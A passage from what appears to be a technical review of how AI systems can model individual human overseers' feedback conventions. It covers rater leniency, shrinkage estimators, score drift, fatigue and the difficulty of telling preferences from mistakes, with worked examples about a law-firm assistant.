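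Take the figures from the earlier cold-start example, in which overseers typically differ from the average by 10 points and a single score typically lands 20 points from the overseer's own average. Then τ² is 100, and V is 400 divided by the number of scores:

| Scores so far | ω | Typical error using the population average | Typical error using her own scores | Typical error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
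| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 10 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

If a new supervisor's first four scores average 20 points above normal, the system treats her as 10 points above. If the gap is still 20 after twelve scores, it treats her as 15 above. The estimate moves gradually from the population's average toward hers, so there is no need to set a point for switching between them.

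Shrinkage does best on average in every row, but not for every person. After four scores, it does worse than the overseer's own scores alone for anyone who is really more than about 17 points from the average, and worse than no correction for anyone within about 6 points. If overseers' averages follow a bell curve, about 8% of people are in the first group and about 44% are in the second. But people in the second group lose at most 5 points of accuracy each, while someone 20 points from the average gains about 9 compared with no correction.

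### Older models of raters

Psychologists and examiners have long estimated how severe each rater is. In 1989, Linacre published the version of the Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol apply to hate speech. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes later versions in which raters also differ in consistency or become more severe as they work.

A parallel line of research began in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true answers. Much like I-SABL, the method alternates between two steps. It uses its current guess at the answers to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of error, then uses those error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to reliable observers. Researchers later adopted it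 for labels from crowds of online workers.

The original method estimates each observer's error rates separately, which is unreliable for someone who has labelled only a few items. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes a hierarchical version that draws everyone's error rates from a shared distribution, which pulls estimates based on few labels towards the typical rates. In tests by Paun and colleagues in 2018, it generally predicted better than the original. Both versions assume that each item has one true answer, so an overseer who wants something different from her colleagues would be modelled as making many mistakes.

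### PEBS

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to reward models. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the method estimates the spread between people from the data instead of assuming it. It works as follows:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that turns the model's reward into that rater's scores: score = α × reward + β. The slope α reflects how widely the rater spreads scores, and the offset β how high they sit.
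3. Calculate how much the fitted slopes vary between raters, and subtract the variation that sampling noise would cause. The remainder is τ² for slopes. Do the same for offsets.
4. Compute ω for each rater's slope and offset, and move both towards the population's values.

Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM who had each given at least six scores between 0 and 100. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in predicting scores left out of the fit:

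| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without a fitted line | 27.13 |
| One line for the whole population | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The shrunk lines cut the error by 8.6% compared with the population line. Separate lines without shrinkage cut it by 7.0%, so most of the gain comes from recognising that raters differ, and only about a fifth from shrinkage. The shrunk line still beat the separate one for 77% of raters.

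However, most of these raters were past the cold start. Raj also tested the method with fewer scores per person. Separate lines then needed 20 scores to match the population line, while shrunk lines did better than it with five. With about three scores, shrinkage did worse than the population line, and Raj advises against using it until a rater has given five. The formula for ω can't cause such a loss on average if its variances are right, so the most likely explanation is that a line through three noisy points gives poor estimates of those variances.

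Most of the benefit came from shrinking each rater's offset, which on its own reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for shrinking only the slopes. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the model's rewards at random, so it must reflect how high people score in general, not what they think of particular answers. Offsets typically differed by 10.8 points between raters, and single scores typically missed the population line by 23.5 points. Both fitted figures are close to those in the worked example.

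In a stricter test, Raj predicted scores in conversations that the method had not seen. The gain fell to 5.9%, while *P-GenRM* (2026), which groups similar users around learned prototypes, reached 8.1%. Shrinking towards the population average is therefore not always best.

Compared with the population line, PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that PEBS pulls people with few scores hardest towards the average, and that these people may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. In the worked example, though, the overseers who would do better with no correction are those close to the average. Those far from it would do better only if their own scores were used alone.

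#### Why the ranking stays the same

Multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant can't change their order. Suppose the supervisor's line is 10 × reward + 60 and a stricter colleague's is 5 × reward + 40. Two summaries with rewards of 1 and 2 would get 70 and 80 from her and 45 and 50 from him, so both put the same summary first. In Raj's data, the model predicted which of two answers a rater preferred 68.3% of the time, with or without shrinkage. (One rater's shrunk slope was slightly negative, which would reverse the order.)

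An assistant that drafts several summaries and sends the one with the highest predicted score would therefore send the same one to everybody. PEBS helps it interpret a 60 from this supervisor, or combine her scores with other people's. But comparisons already remove differences in leniency, so a system that learns only from comparisons would benefit little from the leniency correction, which brought most of the gain.

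Corrected rewards can still affect rankings if developers use them to train a new model. When Raj used them to relabel comparisons and retrained, accuracy for people outside the training set rose by 8.8 points in a single run with one base model and by an average of 12.9 points with another.

#### Demographic data and other base models

Starting a new overseer from the average for her demographic group would hardly help, because people evidently differ far more within such groups than between them. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the fitted slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

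*Beyond Demographics* (2025) points to the same conclusion. Language models trained to predict individual ratings did better with a label identifying the annotator than with demographic details, and adding the details to the label didn't help. The models also didn't learn demographic patterns that carried over to new annotators, for whom a system would need such patterns most.

PEBS failed badly on some base models, though not in tests with real raters. On PRISM, it improved all three base models that Raj tried. The failures came on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria as five raters. With reward models trained only to predict coherence, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models gave nearly all answers similar scores, which left little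 variation for fitting a slope. When Raj trained the same two base models to predict only verbosity, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by about 43% but raised the error on verbosity, so in both cases the error rose on the criterion used in training. Developers should therefore check that a reward model separates good answers from bad before they correct its scale for each person.

### Shrinking differences in taste

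A learner can also keep its estimates of what each overseer wants close to the average. A mixed-effects model combines effects that everyone shares with deviations for each person. *Who and What?* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which gives each annotator a personal baseline, and recommends considering it even for tasks that seem less subjective. A richer model also lets people differ in how much they value particular features.

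Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, built such a model for generated images. It scores each image on 50 shared features and gives person u the weights

λᵤ = G + bᵤ

where G is the same for everyone and bᵤ is the personal deviation. Training looks for the values that best explain people's choices, minus a penalty proportional to the squared size of each deviation. Someone who has made only a few choices can't outweigh the penalty, so their weights stay close to G. Unlike PEBS, this model can change the ranking, because one person may value bright colours and another dislike them.

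Bai and colleagues tested it on 631 people, keeping 50 choices per person for testing. Personal weights predicted 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more choices correctly than shared weights, even among people with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from. Fitting G and the deviations together added 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 choices and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for the group with the fewest. The alternative to fitting them together also pulled each person's weights towards a shared set, so the test compared two forms of shrinkage. The lack of a gain in the smallest-data group is therefore little evidence against restraint, even though restraint should matter most when data are scarce.

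*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives evidence against staying at the average for long. Its method describes each user by a few dimensions of taste that are common to all users. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, it beat a pooled reward model by 10 to 15% on a measure of ranking accuracy. A separate model for each user did poorly. So a system can depart from the average early if earlier users have shown which departures are plausible, and this brings the fourth view close to the second.

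### Giving overseers a common standard

Developers can also reduce the differences between overseers before any feedback arrives, which leaves the system less to infer. They can give overseers the same instructions and have them practise until they score alike.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested this by randomly assigning 60 people to three sets of instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

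| Instructions | Average agreement between pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no visible benefit, and people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions. A one-sentence instruction to "score for quality" would probably help the law firm's supervisors as little.

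Practice helps too. The annotators in *RoboJudge* (2026) scored videos from 1 to 5 and received feedback over four rounds, each based on 100 practice videos. The share of scores that matched exactly rose from 33% to 53%, and the share within one point from 76% to 92%. In medical education, *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that training raised a measure of consistency between raters from 0.04 to 0.64. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports a smaller improvement among psychiatrists judging patients' capacity for work. Intensive training may have increased their agreement, but by less than the parties involved had hoped, and it left reliability unchanged.

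The reviewers Zhang and Esposito studied shared a rubric, yet they were 1.40 standard deviations apart on the agent's response delays and only 0.13 apart on the structure of the conversation. They disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. Instructions that replace "too long" with "over two seconds" might therefore narrow the gap. Correcting the scores afterwards would require a separate offset for each criterion, all estimated from a new overseer's few scores.

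Higher agreement doesn't prove that the standard is right. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), two coders converged on a strict rule after training but often disagreed with the project's earlier labels, because the old and new standards conflicted on more than half of the test cases. People may also agree for different reasons. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators chose a label and noted which of 12 guidelines supported it. When they cited different guidelines, they still chose the same label 57% of the time.

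Some projects select annotators as well as train them. *SafeTutors* (2026) required at least 80% agreement with reference labels before people could start the main task, and *PLLuM* (2025) admitted only annotators who agreed enough with experts. This keeps out careless workers, but also careful ones who disagree with the reference. The resulting data will make people look more alike than they are, and a system that estimates τ² from these data will shrink its estimate for a dissenting newcomer too far toward the average.

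A page of sample summaries marked 50, 70 and 90 could get the law firm's supervisors to use the scale the same way. But if every sample marked 90 puts the termination clause first, a supervisor who would rather see the payment terms there may start scoring against her own judgement, and the assistant won't learn what she wants. That is acceptable if the firm hired her to apply its house style. If the summaries are for her own use, the samples have replaced the preferences the assistant was supposed to learn.

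## How far overseers' conventions differ and whether they hold still

Adapting to an overseer is worthwhile only if she differs from other overseers by more than she varies herself, and the benefit lasts only as long as her habits do. The methods described so far mostly assume that overseers differ this much and that their habits last. The most detailed counts of feedback habits date from 2015 and come from people who trained cartoon animals. Studies from 2023 to 2026 also measure how scores and choices change over time.

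### How common each habit is

Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by how often the trainer responded to correct and incorrect actions. Balanced trainers responded to more than half of each, and inactive trainers responded to fewer than half of each. Reward-focused trainers responded to more than half of the correct actions but not of the incorrect ones, and punishment-focused trainers did the reverse.

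| Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers training a dog | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Online workers training a dog | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the contrast. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. In the second study, which included only four people without such experience, 62 of 83 sessions began reward-focused, compared with 64 of 144 in the first.

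The online workers also had a financial reason to comment on everything, since they earned a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy. Their counts leave out sessions in which the dog learned less than half of the task, which may exclude some trainers who said little. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow hardly changed the proportions, so they seem to depend more on who the overseers are and what they are paid for than on what the learner looks like. A system that starts from one group's proportions could therefore be badly wrong about another group.

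Hardly anyone in either group used silence mainly to signal approval, but these people were training a beginner. A supervisor who takes over a competent assistant has less reason to reward each success, so punishment-focused habits may be more common among such supervisors than in these groups.

To see whether habits lasted, Loftin and colleagues classified the two halves of each session separately. Trainers kept the same strategy in 84.7% of sessions in the first volunteer study and in 76 of 83 (92%) in the second. The most common change in the first study was from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because trainers began to point out the remaining errors once the dog was mostly right. The measure is coarse, since a trainer who gave no feedback on 10% of errors in the first half and 45% in the second would count as unchanged. It also covers very little time, because a hundred actions take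 less than four minutes with a rat every two seconds.

Mistakes were fairly rare. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit signals contradicted the target, as did 3.4% of those from online workers in the experiment with dogs and robots. At these rates, one word of praise favours "correct" by about 11 to 1 when it comes from a volunteer and 28 to 1 when it comes from an online worker. Participants blamed their mistakes on pressing the wrong button and bad timing. They could see at a glance whether the dog had run towards the rat, so error rates are probably higher in work that is harder to judge, such as checking contracts.

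### A five-dimensional model

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, describe an overseer by five numbers, which they use to make simulated trainers behave more like people:

- Frequency: the share of actions that receive feedback.
- Delay: the average time from the start of the latest action to the signal.
- Strictness: how good an action must be before the overseer praises it.
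- Bias: ½ + ½ × (share of actions praised − share of actions that were the best available).
- Accuracy: the share of all actions that receive correct feedback.

If half of a robot's actions are the best available and the overseer praises 70% of all its actions, her bias is 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral.

The researchers measured these numbers for 22 people who gave feedback to a robot arm as it tried to lower a cup over a small robot. About half of the people left some actions without feedback, and 90% leaned slightly towards praise. They differed more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in strictness and bias. This helps a new system, which can measure frequency and delay without knowing what the overseer wants.

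The accuracy figure counts silence as a failure, so some of the apparent differences in accuracy may be differences in how often people comment. Someone who comments on half of the actions and is always right scores 50%, the same as someone who comments on every action and is wrong half the time.

Participants also adjusted a simulated trainer until it seemed to give feedback the way they did. Their settings for bias correlated with their actual behaviour (0.63), but their settings for delay and strictness did not, and the correlation for accuracy (0.33) could have been due to chance. If an assistant asks a new supervisor about her habits, her answer may be useful for judging whether she leans towards praise but poor for judging how strict she is.

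The model describes how people differ from one another but not how one person changes over time. Yet one participant reported tolerating wrong attempts at first and then giving "more bad feedback to push it to catch faster".

### Judging the learner against its own past

Such a change may be a response to the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in 2017 by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each participant first saw the dog make two walks that were bad, alright or good. On the third walk every dog behaved in the alright way, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that walk, on a scale from −50 to 50:

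| Earlier walks | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn praise after bad walks and criticism after the others. A fixed standard can't explain that. Nor does the advantage, which measures an action against the learner's usual behaviour, fit exactly. A dog that repeats what it always does has an advantage of zero, so the alright dogs should have received neutral feedback, but people criticised them. Participants may have expected the dog to improve and penalised it for standing still. (The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.)

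MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that reads feedback as improvement over current behaviour. After each action a, it changes the parameters θ of the system's policy by

α × f × ∇π(a) / π(a)

Here f is the feedback, π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action, ∇ is the direction in which that probability rises fastest, and α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

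This protects what the system has learned when an overseer stops praising it. Suppose another learner rates each action by its average feedback and counts silence as zero. The right action earns 10 points once and then gets silence three times, so its average falls to 2.5. If a worse action averages 3 points, that learner switches to it, while COACH keeps the right action.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH provably reaches a policy that no small change would improve. People's feedback evidently doesn't quite equal the advantage, although the researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. COACH also learns nothing when a reward-focused trainer stays silent, whereas I-SABL would treat that silence as evidence of an error.

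*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the same question over a whole course of training. Its 749 participants taught virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started beside the door, so the teacher first had to train it to move away from home and then train it to come back. The researchers then shuffled the order of each person's feedback on the same move from the same tile and gave the result to 1,000 simulated dogs. None of these dogs learned the task, whichever participant's feedback they received. People had therefore been changing their feedback as the dog changed. But the task required this, because constant praise for heading home would have kept the dog beside the door, so the experiment shows that people can adjust their feedback but is weaker evidence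 that they usually do.

It also contains a direct test of forgetting. One type of dog gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback on a move, while another averaged all the feedback on that move equally. Neither took later rewards into account. After five rewards followed by one punishment, the first would avoid the move and the second would still favour it. People fully trained 47 to 51% of the dogs that mostly forgot, compared with 26 to 27% of those that remembered everything equally. Forgetting has an advantage in this task because the lesson reverses halfway through.

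### How numerical scores drift

Scores can shift even when the learner's behavior stays the same. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them they were repeats. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the others scored it from 0 to 10. The study took about half an hour.

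| Type of feedback | Same feedback on the repeat |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Scores look as consistent as good/bad labels if scores within 2 points of each other count as matching. That is generous, since two random scores would match 40% of the time. Random good/bad labels would match half the time.

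Average feedback also shifted by more than about 5% of the scale for 74 of the 90 people, rising for 48 and falling for 26. A statistical test found a significant change between the two halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave labels. Differences between people were more common. The average scorer differed significantly from 84% of the other scorers, and the average labeller from 58% of the other labellers. These are separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person's way of scoring is recognisable even while it drifts.

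Yu and colleagues' remedy, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), works out from each person's own scores which ones mean approval:

1. Split the first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group.
2. Put every new score in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. Treat high scores as praise and low ones as criticism, with more weight for scores far from the other group.
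4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, move the lowest of the high scores down and the highest of the low scores up.

A 7 can count as criticism from someone who mostly gives 9s. Yu and colleagues trained a separate robot model on each person's feedback. On a scale from −50 to 14, models trained with STEADY earned 5.1 points more than those trained on raw scores, and 4.2 more than those trained on the other group's good/bad labels.

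The weakest method compared each score with the average of the last 20 and fell 6.1 points short of STEADY. Twenty clips covered little more than one attempt at the button, so the average would have fallen during a poor attempt, and mediocre moves would have counted as good. With such a short window, a system can treat a drop in its own performance as a change in the overseer's standards.

### Changes over days and weeks

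When overseers choose between two options, they have no rating scale to use differently over time, so a changed answer suggests a change in their target or a mistake. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six comparisons repeated throughout. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

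These figures fit the 68% agreement that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. In that study, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. With 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it makes sense to give "much better" more weight than "slightly better".

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Change was concentrated in some people. For the 153 whose answers and models both varied most, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted, and this trend was clear in three of four tests. These results may understate the problem, because the analysis includes only the most persistent third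 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks.

Some people relied increasingly on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have settled on what they believed, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue, but that it can't tell the two apart from people's choices alone, so they recommend asking people for their reasons.

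Ratings of single items can be much less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a PRISM participant who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper selected that case for its inconsistency, but it also looked at a set of ratings in which people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a 100-point scale. In 17% of cases where the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart. The less consistent half of the raters also judged requests 13 points less harmful on average, so discarding inconsistent raters would change the standard for harm as well as reduce the noise.

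Stability also depends on what overseers are asked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators were highly consistent when they judged pairs of answers again after a long delay, with the order reversed. They were rating how similar the answers were, and a change of mood probably affects that less than it affects which answer they prefer.

### Fatigue and distress

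*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests they had stopped considering each tweet carefully.

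Nobody measured fatigue, so it is an inference here. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches took longer and overlapped with the end of term, so academic pressure may have contributed. The students could not see one another's labels, but some may have worked side by side, which would also raise agreement. How fast they worked made no difference.

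*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain could push many overseers in the same direction. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of raters. If strained raters make a fifth of all judgements, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting answer, a pooled preference that would have been 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't correct this shift. The audit would check whether raters' choices change with time on task and recent exposure to distressing material, after allowing for the topic, the model version and any new instructions.

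### How quickly to forget

Old feedback is useful if the overseer's habits change slowly compared with the noise in each signal. Suppose her general level of scoring typically moves by w points between one score and the next, and a single score typically misses that level by s points. A standard result for tracking a drifting quantity gives the best long-run weight for the newest score:

K = P / (P + s²), where P = w²/2 + √(w⁴/4 + w²s²)

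With s = 20, as in the earlier examples, the newest score should get 5% of the weight if her level moves by 1 point per score, and each score loses half its influence after about 14 more scores. If her level moves by 5 points per score, the newest score should get 22%, and each score loses half its influence after about three more. If her level never moves, all scores should always count equally.

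These findings suggest that a system should forget different conventions at different rates. An overseer's habit of commenting mainly on good work or mainly on bad work usually held steady within a session, so a system can estimate it by averaging many signals, although none of these studies tracked the habit for months. The system needs to update its estimate of how high or low she tends to rate more quickly, because that can shift within half an hour. Signals from the end of a long session may deserve less weight as soon as they arrive, since following them would mean adapting to her tiredness.

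Feedback that depends on the learner's progress needs a different solution. If the law firm's assistant deleted the supervisor's early praise once its work improved, it would lose good evidence. It could instead store each piece of feedback with a record of how good its work was at the time. Praise for a summary in the first week would then still show that the summary was better than the others from that week, even if the same summary would get a complaint now.

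## Telling a convention from a preference or a mistake

Different combinations of target, convention and mistake can produce the same few signals. Some would produce the same signals however long the system watches, so more data of the same kind will never show which one is right.

### Two explanations for the same nods

Take a task with two actions, A and B, one of which is right. The overseer nods after A and shakes her head after B. Two explanations fit:

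| Explanation | Signal after A | Signal after B |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A, and a nod means yes | Nod | Shake |
| She wants B, and a nod means no | Nod | Shake |

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. If she misjudges one action in ten, both predict a nod after 90% of the As and 10% of the Bs. Every signal is equally likely under either explanation, so a system that gave each a 50% chance at the start will still do so after a thousand signals. Xie and colleagues note that interaction-grounded learning always faces this problem, because for every task there is another with the opposite rewards and identical feedback.

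Only an assumption from outside the data can break the tie. Three kinds will do it:

- A known meaning for some signals. If the overseer once says "good" after A, and still misjudges one action in ten, the probability that she wants A rises to 90%. So does the probability that her nods mean yes.
- An asymmetric set of possible tasks. Add a third action, C, and suppose that exactly one of the three is right. If she nods only after A, a nod can't mean no, because B and C would then both be right. The T-shaped corridor that Grizou and colleagues describe has a similar asymmetry.
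- Mostly bad behaviour at the start, which interaction-grounded learning relies on. The commonest signal must then mean disapproval.

According to Xie and colleagues, known good behaviour works as well as known bad behaviour, but the designer has to know which it is. This makes the last assumption risky for a new overseer. If she takes over a competent assistant that its designer still treats as a beginner, the system will interpret her usual approval as disapproval.

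Comparisons leave similar gaps. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the reward model gives each answer an average value and a spread. Doubling every average and every spread changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons alone can't determine either. Knowing how likely an answer's value is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds determines both. For example, if the value follows a bell curve, with an 84% chance of being above 50 points and a 16% chance of being above 80, the average must be 65 and the spread 15.

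Groups of overseers raise the same difficulty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal which types of annotator a group contains, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair of answers, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish them, even though their members rank the answers differently.

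### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simpler explanation isn't a reliable way to find the right one. They describe a person by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation can't recover the reward from her behaviour alone, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the same behaviour.

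Three of the rival accounts are especially simple:

- She wants nothing in particular and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds every time.
- She wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. These three accounts are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is longer because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is. Reversing both the reward and the planner of any account adds almost nothing to its length, so a preference for short programs can't separate what she wants from its opposite. The two explanations of the nods are related by the same kind of reversal.

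The argument about realistic accounts is weaker than the argument about reversal because it rests on a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as the difficulty of measuring a single bias precisely. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since program length depends on the language. But the reversal argument alone shows that a system needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that the system can't get from observation.

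People infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Feedback systems rely on them too. I-SABL assumes that trainers are right more often than wrong. This is sensible, but the trainer's feedback could not have established it, because in a task with two actions, a 10% error rate with the real target fits every signal exactly as well as a 90% error rate with the opposite target.

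### How errors in the model spread

A system's assumptions about people will also be inexact, even when they are broadly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much error this causes in the reward a system infers from watching people act. It measures the error in the model of the person by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and grows as they get worse.

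Their first result is that when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, a model of a person can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very wrong reward. The reward's squared error can exceed half of the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards. However, the proof uses a person who behaves as the model predicts except at the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

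Their second result puts a limit on the damage:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The number c measures how sharply the probability of the person's behaviour falls as the reward moves away from the value that best explains it. If the model error is 0.02 and c is 0.4, the squared reward error is at most 0.1 on average, and halving the model error halves this limit. If c is only 0.04, the limit is 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when behaviour is weak evidence about the reward, which is usual in a cold start.

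The bound needs two conditions. First, the data must have a single best explanation, which rules out the nod example. Second, behaviour must respond steadily to the reward, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. An overseer could break the equivalent condition for feedback if she praises good work but says nothing about excellent work because she has nothing to add.

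Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from an almost ideal pilot towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell. Small model errors never caused large reward errors.

*Human irrationality* (2021) warns about larger errors. In its simulations, assuming that a biased person was merely noisy did far more harm than the bias itself. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. A system that assumed she could see both would conclude that the nearby reward was nearly as good. The two papers are compatible, since treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is not a small model error.

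The most important distinction between errors in interpreting feedback conventions is whether they change the size of a preference or its direction. Suppose the true reward difference between two summaries is 2, and an overseer is half as consistent as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. She picks the better summary 73% of the time, so the system infers a difference of only 1 but still ranks the summaries correctly. If the system instead reverses the meaning of her signals, it will give her the worse summary every time.

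### Five low scores

The assistant at the law firm sends its new supervisor five reports of ten pages each. She scores all of them at about 50, although its work usually gets 70. She may dislike long reports, she may score everyone low, or she may have skimmed the reports and missed the main points. Five more long reports would not help, because she would score them at 50 in all three cases. These observations would:

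| Next observation | If she dislikes length | If she scores everyone low | If she misread them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-page version of one report | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| The same long report, read again with care | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Her scores for colleagues' short reports | About 70 | About 50 | About 70 |

To tell whether the overseer dislikes length or tends to give low scores, the assistant should send a short version. To tell whether she dislikes length or misread the report, it needs her to read a long report again. Either result will also show whether she tends to give low scores or misread the report.

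A single new score is weak evidence. If an overseer's scores typically differ by 20 points from what her habits would lead us to expect, as in the earlier examples, a 70 for one short report is only 1.6 times as likely if she dislikes length as if she scores everyone low. An average of 70 across four short reports is about 7 times as likely. Showing her long and short versions side by side should distinguish the two explanations in fewer attempts, because the topic and her mood are then the same for both versions.

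She might be strict and also dislike length. Sachdeva and Boudol allow for this by adding a term to the Rasch model for how much more severe a rater is on one item than on others. For the supervisor, general severity would lower all her scores, and the extra term would lower her scores for long reports further. But the term would be the same whether she disliked long reports or always skimmed them, so it can't replace a second reading.

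### Items with known answers

An item with a known answer can reveal a convention directly. If the system already knows that B is wrong in a practice case and the overseer nods at B, the system learns that this overseer nods to mean no. In the law firm, the assistant could note how the supervisor reacts to a summary that a senior partner has already checked. If she says nothing, her silence is evidence about her habits, since the quality of the summary is not in doubt.

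Such items can also show whether people are paying attention and understand the scale. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers in a similarity rating task. Annotators, who rated similarity from 1 to 5, gave these pairs a 5 in 46 of 48 judgements and never rated them below 4. This suggests that they used the top of the scale properly, but it doesn't show whether their finer judgements were reliable.

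*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking annotators with "golden questions", which have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary questions. The paper models a careless annotator as someone who sometimes judges properly and otherwise picks at random, so she is easiest to detect when careful people nearly all agree. Suppose she judges properly 60% of the time. If 95% of careful people choose A, she chooses it 77% of the time, which is visibly lower, but if only 55% of them choose A, she chooses it 53% of the time, and it would take thousands of answers to tell her from a careful person. In an experiment with paid annotators, golden questions revealed behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option.

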